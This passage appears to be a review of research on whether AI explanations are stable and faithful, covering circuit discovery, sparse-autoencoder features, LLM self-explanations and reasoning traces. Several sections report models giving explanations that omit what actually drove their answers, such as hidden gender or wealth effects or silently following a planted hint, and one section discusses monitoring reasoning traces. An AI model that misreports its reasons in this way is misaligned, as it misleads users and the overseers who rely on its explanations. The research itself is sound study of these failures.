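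*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits in real language models change when the analysis changes. The study covers GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, on three standard tasks. In *indirect object identification*, the model has to continue a text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two tasks are making a verb agree with its subject and choosing an end year later than the start year.

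They first calculated the exact effect of a single edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt by replacing the edge's value with the one from an altered prompt. The standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. An edge can therefore look important on one set of prompts and unimportant on another, and small differences in score lead to different circuits when a method keeps only the highest-scoring edges.

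Next, they varied the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index. Here, the index is the share of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both. Circuit error is the share of examples on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats (100 times) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
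| Generate new datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges. Oddly, resampling the original data caused more disagreement than generating new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism varies less, but new datasets are samples too, so this doesn't seem to explain the difference. They also found circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

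Changing the analyst's settings could have a much larger effect. For the task about years, one version of attribution patching found a circuit of 28 edges in a Llama model. Méloux and colleagues then changed what replaced the removed values, and took the median of scores across prompts instead of the sum. The new circuit had 10 edges, and the Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that only three of them were in the first circuit. Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. On indirect object identification, two methods found circuits with just one edge in common, but this is weaker evidence because both circuits were poor explanations, disagreeing with the model on 69% of examples.

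Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which more data can't cure. Some of the instability they measured may come from small samples and rough approximations, which better methods could reduce. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. (A later section covers attempts to certify circuits as stable.)

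### What replaces a removed signal

Removing an edge or a neuron requires putting something in its place. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses an average, and *resampling* (or interchange) uses the value from another prompt. The choice affects both the circuit and its score. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with the same threshold for deleting edges. The circuits had 353 edges on average with interchange and 2,195 with zero ablation, although their accuracy was similar (91% and 88%).

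A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so they test a larger circuit than the one they report. Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that the circuit-finding method selected.

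*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports two experiments showing that two kinds of ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin (the gap between its raw scores for the right and wrong options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standards, this is a robust causal finding, because the effect also carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing neurons selected on the original questions cut the margin on ten new questions by 24%.

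But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly constant across questions. It was typically 2.53, and on one question it typically differed from the average on the others by only 0.12. Zeroing therefore changed a typical neuron's activity about 21 times as much as resampling did. If the effect on the margin is roughly proportional to the change in activity, resampling should change the margin by only about 1%, which is close to what Yavuz found.

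Zero ablation and resampling give different results here because they test different claims. Zeroing tests whether the answer depends on the neuron's usual level of activity, while resampling tests whether the answer depends on how the neuron responded to this particular question. A calculator stops working without its battery, but the battery's voltage doesn't depend on which sum it is doing. Similarly, these neurons would affect the answer about Paris, but the claim that they carry information about Paris would be false, as far as Yavuz could detect. Testing robustness to rephrasing couldn't reveal this error, because a signal that is the same for every question is also the same for every rephrasing.

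### Two analysts and a regulator

Disagreement between circuits matters most when someone has to rely on the conclusions drawn from them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file compatible accounts. The test case was again GPT-2 small performing indirect object identification.

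Mahale varied seven choices: the score used to rank edges, the kind of ablation, the method of altering prompts, the measure of success, the threshold for an acceptable circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One method for ranking edges crashed on every run, leaving 15,840 combinations. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a simple claim about whether the behaviour arises mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread across the model.

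If N combinations produce claims and n_c of them produce claim c, the chance that two different combinations disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

| What the two analysts have in common | Chance that their claims differ |
|---|---|
| Only the model, task and tool | 73.2% |
| The same random seed | 73.1% |
| The same kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| The same measure of success | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

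The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour arises in early layers and is widely distributed. The second most common (28%) was that it arises in late layers and involves few components. A regulator who received both could not tell from the documents which to believe.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so it isn't surprising that their descriptions differ. About a third of the claims came from 10-edge circuits, which picked the right name only about half the time, no better than guessing. An analyst could defend each setting separately and still refuse to report a circuit that doesn't perform the task, so 73.2% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. The 27.1% is harder to dismiss because it concerns only whether the behaviour is mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

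The circuits weren't arbitrary, however. The corresponding figure for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, compared with 27.1% for the discovered ones. But discovered circuits of 1,000 edges still disagreed about half the time, while random circuits of that size or larger all lead to the same claim because they touch every component. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a repeat on a second model.

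### Several ways to change one answer

Yavuz's other experiment used two-step questions and followed a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

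Across similar questions, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. The full group was rarely necessary. For the question about Scar, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

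Like the first loan applicant's two ways of getting approved, these subsets do not conflict. Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure, which makes sense because a small push is enough to change an answer that was already close. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin and 4 of the 13 with a large one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large margins after looking at some of the data.

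Some of the effect was also unrelated to the intermediate answer. Overwriting the same neurons with values from a different two-step question typically removed 85 to 92% of the model's margin. The neurons affect how the model answers the question, but the evidence doesn't justify calling them the "Simba neurons".

### Do different circuits do different things?

Makou and colleagues offer the best reply to findings like these. They argue that methods such as ACDC choose more or less arbitrarily among many circuits that perform the same computation. They tested this on a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of them. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five word sets for each of five Pythia models,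 ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from rerunning the method. Their average Jaccard index was 0.366, and two circuits for the same frequency band scored only 0.385. Makou and colleagues then took the edges that ACDC had found for only one band and added them to the edges it had found for every band. The added edges helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they weren't specialized for rare or common words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

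To check that their tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablation had shown that the rules relied on different components, the tests detected the difference.

This study also provides some of the clearest evidence that reproducible parts of an explanation are more likely to be causally important. Of the edges ACDC found for every band, 57 to 82% appeared in all three repeated runs, compared with 1 to 2% of the edges it found for only one band. Those single-band edges had an accuracy of zero on their own. Keeping only the edges found in most of the repeated runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. In the largest model, though, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so many edges that appeared less consistently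 were also needed.

Mahale disputes that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but circuits of their accuracy would agree about that often by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.015. This is a good reason not to call all the circuits equivalent, but it doesn't show that they compute the answer differently. Circuits that guess have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Even when two circuits are each right 95% of the time, a low kappa shows only that their few errors fall on different examples. Both sets of results could be correct, because Makou and colleagues compared working circuits from one method with one threshold per model, while Mahale compared good and bad circuits from many settings.

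Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that differ by penalizing each new search for reusing edges from circuits already found. On indirect object identification, they found two circuits in GPT-2 small with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each got every example right when run alone, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many different mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

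Some of their own results suggest instead that a few shared edges may account for much of the circuits' accuracy. An 11-edge circuit made from the edges their circuits shared was more than 90% accurate. When they deleted the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model, about 93% of the other circuit's edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46%. If the other circuit had been a complete alternative, accuracy should have fallen much less, unless the deletion also disrupted the rest of the model.

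Even those edges aren't indispensable individually. Chen and colleagues narrowed the core to three edges, which alone were 86.7% accurate. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. As with overdetermined causes, an analyst who tested the edges one at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered.

The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must explain. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to choose the right name, and the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.340. This fits the result for networks that learned several logic gates, where more demanding behaviour also left fewer possible explanations. Disagreement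 between circuits may sometimes mean that the analysts specified the behaviour too narrowly.

### Is a unique explanation necessary?

Another reply is that explanations only have to let us predict and control the model, so it doesn't matter if there are several. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously in their study of logic gates. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

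This works when the explanations make the same predictions about every intervention we care about. It fails for "not P" and "Q and not P", which give the same output on all ordinary inputs but different outputs when someone forces P and Q to 0. It would also fail for an engineer who wanted to remove a behaviour by changing a few layers if one report attributed the behaviour to early layers and another to late ones. An intervention can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons reliably weakens the model's answers about capitals, but someone who thought the neurons stored facts about particular cities would be wrong about what else the change would affect.

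Another fair objection is that results from networks with a handful of neurons may not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that someone needs to show why the problem would disappear in larger networks. They tested one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

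Evidence from language models mostly suggests that circuits become less stable as models get larger. Among the Pythia models, the Jaccard index for repeated runs on the same band fell from 0.795 in the smallest to 0.385 in the largest. These models all have fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models also have more edges to choose from, so we can't infer from these results how stable a circuit in a leading commercial model would be.

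### Features that change with the random seed

Many newer circuits are built from features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of attention heads and neurons. This only helps if another autoencoder would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features in each pair twice, once by the directions that detect features and once by the directions that rebuild the activity, each time making the overall match as close as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match.

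Autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia 160M. Those with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older autoencoder design was more stable than the newer design that was mainly used.

A feature can have a clear meaning even if a second analysis doesn't find it. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly accurately where it would be active, but the other autoencoder had nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

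Autoencoders that perform well don't necessarily learn the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Autoencoders trained on a small fraction of the data often reproduced the model's activity almost as well as those trained on 500 million tokens. But for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full-data autoencoder after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. They also proved that the features will match given enough data, but the proof assumes, among other things, that there is a single best set of features.

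In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to see which features recur. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, with an average of about 75%. That average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the studies used different models and autoencoder sizes, and this test was more lenient because it compared only the directions that rebuild the activity.

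Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because the unstable features were active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

Although the unstable features changed individually from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. If a concept occupies a plane rather than a single direction, many pairs of features describe it equally well, and the random seed determines which pair the autoencoder learns. Checking whether one particular feature recurs would then be too strict a test, and it would be fairer to compare the regions that the features cover together.

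Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these reproduced the model's activity nearly as well as ordinary ones. As with the circuits, reproducibility was evidence that a feature mattered to the model's output, but not that its English description was correct, because an analyst can misread what a direction means even if an autoencoder finds it every time.

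## Are the reasons a language model states steady, and are they its real ones?

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier than searching it for a circuit. The reasons are fairly steady when the model has to choose them from a fixed list, and they often help an observer predict its other answers. But a model can give similar reasons every time and never mention what decided the answer.

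### An explanation made of more output

LIME and circuit searches examine a model from outside, whereas the model writes a self-explanation one token at a time, just as it writes its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a self-explanation is unlikely to come from genuine introspection because models have no access to the process that produced the answer. They add that asking for an explanation can influence the decision, and they cite evidence that it sometimes makes answers less accurate. If asking does influence the decision, the model is explaining a slightly different behaviour from the one we wanted to explain.

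If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have caused the answer. In a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, the model writes out steps before answering. Those steps are part of the input when the model produces its answer, so they can influence it, but the answer may not depend on them.

We can ask whether a model gives the same reason again when we repeat or reword the request, and whether its answer depended on that reason.

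### Asking again

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) examined both questions in recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, a model chose one of 13 financial advisers for a client described by 18 features, such as age and income, and named the three features that had influenced it most. In the other task, it rated how risky a prompt was and named three of eight risk categories.

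When models could name the factors in their own words, 93% of the entries in the adviser task changed when the same question was repeated. When they had to pick from the 18 feature names, 24% changed. For the risk task, the figures were 86% and 24%. Most of the apparent instability was therefore rewording. Even the 24% may be a little high, since two features that swap places count as two changes.

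Rewording the request can also change the reasons. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), models decided whether two records described the same thing, and their counterfactual explanations of the same prediction often differed between prompts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for an edit to the input that would change their decision. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but were less likely to change the decision.

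Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested models' reports about their own state, not their reasons for an answer. Four commercial models tried to submit data to a system that always rejected it, and rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. One tool did nothing useful but was described as resetting the model's "processing state". Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average right after a model used it, and by less after a neutral tool. Szeider concludes that such reports don't track progress on the task, but allows that they might accurately track some internal state that the wording had changed. Synonym tests leave a similar doubt, because new wording may change a model's actual reasons as well as its stated ones.

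A model can give steady reasons that aren't its real ones. Pawar and colleagues measured each feature's necessity (how often changing it changed the output) and sufficiency (how often the output stayed the same when the model saw only that feature). The order in which models listed their three reasons correlated only modestly with these scores, at about 0.35 for either score in the adviser task, and 0.43 and 0.58 in the risk task. In 58% of adviser cases, at least one unnamed feature scored higher than the weakest named one. That comparison is harsh because it sets the best of 15 unnamed features against the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three trials. On average, the three named features were slightly more necessary than the three strongest unnamed ones.

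Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5.4 named largely the same client features, in nearly the same order, at four levels of reasoning effort, but the correlation between that order and the features' necessity ranged from 0.19 to 0.45. We should expect four settings of one model to share mistakes. More reasoning did help the model choose which features to name. It left out a feature more sufficient than one it named in 76% of adviser cases with no reasoning, but in only 40% at the highest setting.

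### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

Pawar and colleagues had ready-made lists of features. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for ordinary questions, where someone first has to identify the candidate causes.

In one study's opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills at similar rates in both versions, and never cited gender. They would pass a stability test that only compared the factors they cited, even though swapping the genders reversed which applicant the model preferred.

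The method has four steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and plausible alternative values for each.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers calculate two scores for each concept and compare them.

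The first score is the concept's causal effect:

effect = average of KL(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the attention dispute, and the average runs over the concept's alternative values. In the nursing example, the split between the two applicants went from 26–74 to 70–30, so the effect of gender is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

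The second score is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. For gender, it was 0. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the two scores across all the concepts in a question. To reduce noise, they estimate the effects and the correlations with a statistical model that pools information from similar questions.

They applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives average faithfulness, with 90% intervals in brackets.

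| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that we can't rank these models, all of which are now old. We can learn more from individual cases. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth, which made the question no less ambiguous, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect (0.64), yet the explanations never mentioned it. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgements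 about social groups.

In a medical case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never her mental status on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

The correlation can be a poor summary. On the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost nothing to correlate. Claude's overall score of 0.45 presumably came mostly from the other questions. GPT-3.5 had the highest average score, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

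### Do the answer and the explanation share causes?

Changing the question shows what the answer depended on, but not whether the explanation came from the same computation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tests for this with *activation patching*, which disrupts a model's normal activity with an altered input and then restores part of that activity.

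They run the model three times. The clean run uses the original question. The corrupted run replaces a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, which lowers the probability of the original answer. The patched run uses the altered question again, but copies in one internal state, at one token and one layer, from the clean run. That state's effect is

probability of the original answer in the patched run − its probability in the corrupted run.

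If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, the effect would be 0.3. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of effects on the answer. The same procedure gives a second grid of effects on the explanation, averaged over its words. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the grids, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. The versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the plain versions in all nine comparisons. For example, the 9-billion-parameter model's score on commonsense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.39. No score on the main measure exceeded 0.51.

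A high score would mean that the same parts of the input and network influenced both the answer and the explanation, but not that the explanation was true. If the answer depended heavily on the words for gender, the explanation "gender played no part" could depend on them just as heavily, and so score highly despite being false.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features shared by a reasoning trace and an answer, then measures how far the answer's probability falls. In two Gemma 2 models, this measure of faithfulness dipped in the early to middle layers and recovered in later layers, while in Qwen models it hardly varied. So for some models, the result depends on which layer the analyst chooses.

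### Using explanations to predict a model

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the model's answer to a different question. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) did this with simple logic in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. If a model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" as a description of a picture, and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl".

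Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features. They predict once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

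gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 0.3, because they would remove 6 of every 20 errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the best models' explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions. Using reasoning traces instead of explanations led to the same conclusion.

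This is good evidence of causal faithfulness in the sense used here, because the explanations helped predict what happened when the input changed. The altered cases also came from real datasets, so they avoid the strange text that deletion produces. Sia and colleagues had warned that a score based on an outside model can change with that model, and averaging over five predictors reduces this problem.

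However, little of the gain required self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 0.36 to 0.32, and for other families it fell by less. Mayne and colleagues still take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which conflicts with the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues. Part of the advantage of a model's own explanations may come from the model having seen its reasoning trace, but Gemma 3 models, which don't produce separate traces, also had a small advantage.

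Mayne and colleagues classed between 5 and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Across all models, the gain was only 0.06 on such dilemmas, compared with 0.43 on predicting diabetes, so a model's average is weak evidence of whether its explanations on a particular subject can be trusted.

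### How much do unsteady models spoil the tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the existing tests suit self-explanations, because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified do not hold. A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Removing a comma can change its answer, so two inputs that look alike to us may differ for the model. A model may also keep its answer after the relevant words are removed, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

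The first objection rules out relying on a single run, but researchers can measure how much the answers vary. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of only 0.78. The actual gain was 0.36, so random variation accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle. When GPT-4o rewrites a question to change one concept, the new wording alone might change the answer. Rewording the question without changing any concept would give a baseline, as different random seeds did for attention weights.

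The third objection partly supports the tests it criticizes. If a model says it relied on certain words but gives the same answer when they are removed, that is some evidence against its explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. It isn't conclusive, because other causes may have been enough to produce the answer on their own. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers still need to test for faithfulness.

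### Planting the right answer

It's hard to judge a faithfulness test when nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve this by planting a known reason for the model's answer. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer that Rihanna is not a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is the faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" is the unfaithful one.

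A measure's *causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B. Every measure except those in the last two rows alters the explanation and records how the answer's probability changes.

| Measure | Checking facts | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
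|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Keep only its first third | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Compare SHAP scores for answer and explanation | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| See if it helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

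Replacing the explanation with dots was the most reliable test overall. The paraphrase test is the closest to a robustness test, because it gives higher scores to explanations that can be reworded without affecting the answer. At best it did little better than guessing, and sometimes it did worse than guessing. In these experiments, at least, that kind of robustness wasn't evidence of faithfulness.

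The last row may not count against Mayne and colleagues, although they also judge explanations by how well they help prediction. Zaman and Srivastava's smaller model predicted the answer to the *same* question. Both explanations about Rihanna point to "no", so they should help equally. Predicting the answer to a different question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer, could distinguish the two explanations.

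The scoring method also affected the results. On fact-checking with Qwen, the dots test scored 0.83 when it measured the change in probability but exactly 0.50 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. A fourth task, on analogies, gave unreliable results because attempts to plant facts in the models often failed. The planted facts included false claims about well-known capital cities, which probably conflicted with what the models had already learned.

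The benchmark uses only two small models, and the researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the planted facts. It also can't evaluate methods that require new explanations for altered questions, such as that of Matton and colleagues.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is more likely to be a real cause of the answer than an explanation written afterward, since the model writes the trace before answering. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in the prompt. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), a sequence of numbers should continue with 1, but the hint suggests 0. All seven versions of the model switched from 1 to 0, and most justified 0 without mentioning the hint. A version trained by the paper's method, which rewards traces for their causal role, wrote that the next number should match the provided answer. In another example, the model correctly set up 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625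 in its trace, which is 0.234375, but gave the result as 0.24609375, the hinted answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier tests in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. It argues that a reasoning trace's causal role depends on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly describes evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. On other questions, a model may keep writing long after settling on an answer.

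A model can give a correct answer after an invalid trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on traces swapped between unrelated maths problems still got 82% of familiar kinds of problem right, without ever writing a valid trace. They may have done useful reasoning that the traces didn't show. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), the final step from trace to answer was less faithful when the model was less certain (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness. The link with certainty is slightly at odds with the finding about difficulty, because models are usually less certain on harder problems. The studies measure faithfulness differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

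People who monitor AI systems may care less about whether a trace is faithful than about whether it helps them catch errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that faithfulness doesn't guarantee this help. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction linked to identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step reflected the real computation. Yet a jury of three GPT models, which saw the code, the trace and the reference answer, was right about whether an analysis was correct only 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

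In a second experiment, a monitor detected when a hint had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, and seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show whether the traces were faithful.

Li and colleagues worked with open models, whose raw traces anyone can read. Some companies may publish only a summary of the trace, which can leave out hesitation and backtracking or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. So even strong evidence that a raw trace is faithful may not apply to its summary.

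## Can the stability of an explanation be guaranteed?

An explanation's stability can be guaranteed for changes of a specified kind and up to a specified size. But most existing guarantees cover something slightly different from the explanation itself, such as the model's output or the result of a vote. They also don't show that the explanation is faithful, since a wrong explanation can be stable.

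### From a search to a certificate

When a search finds no instability, a better search may still find some. A *certificate* is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the result.

Checking the changes one at a time is rarely possible. If each word in a 120-word review has eight synonyms, there are about 34 billion ways to replace four words. Researchers therefore use mathematical shortcuts. One is calculating limits on what a network can output over a region of inputs. Another is *randomised smoothing*, which takes a vote among the network's outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input and relies on a proof that a small change to the input can't shift the vote far.

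### A bound on the output

It would be easy to think that Yin and colleagues offer certificates of stability, because one of their explanation methods is called Certify. But their stability and sensitivity scores are measurements obtained by searching, and Certify bounds the model's output, not the explanation. For all embeddings e′ within a chosen distance of the original text's embeddings e, the method finds numbers such that

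Σ wᵢ·e′ᵢ + b ≤ s(e′) ≤ Σ Wᵢ·e′ᵢ + B,

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. The importance of word i is then wᵢ·eᵢ, taken from the lower bound.

The inequality holds for s, but the importance scores have no such guarantee, because a slightly different text has its own bounds and therefore its own w's and ranking. In one Yelp review of a tyre shop, three replacements (one turned "next morning" into "impending morning") changed the model's score by only 0.01, but the correlation between Certify's rankings before and after the changes was 0.633.

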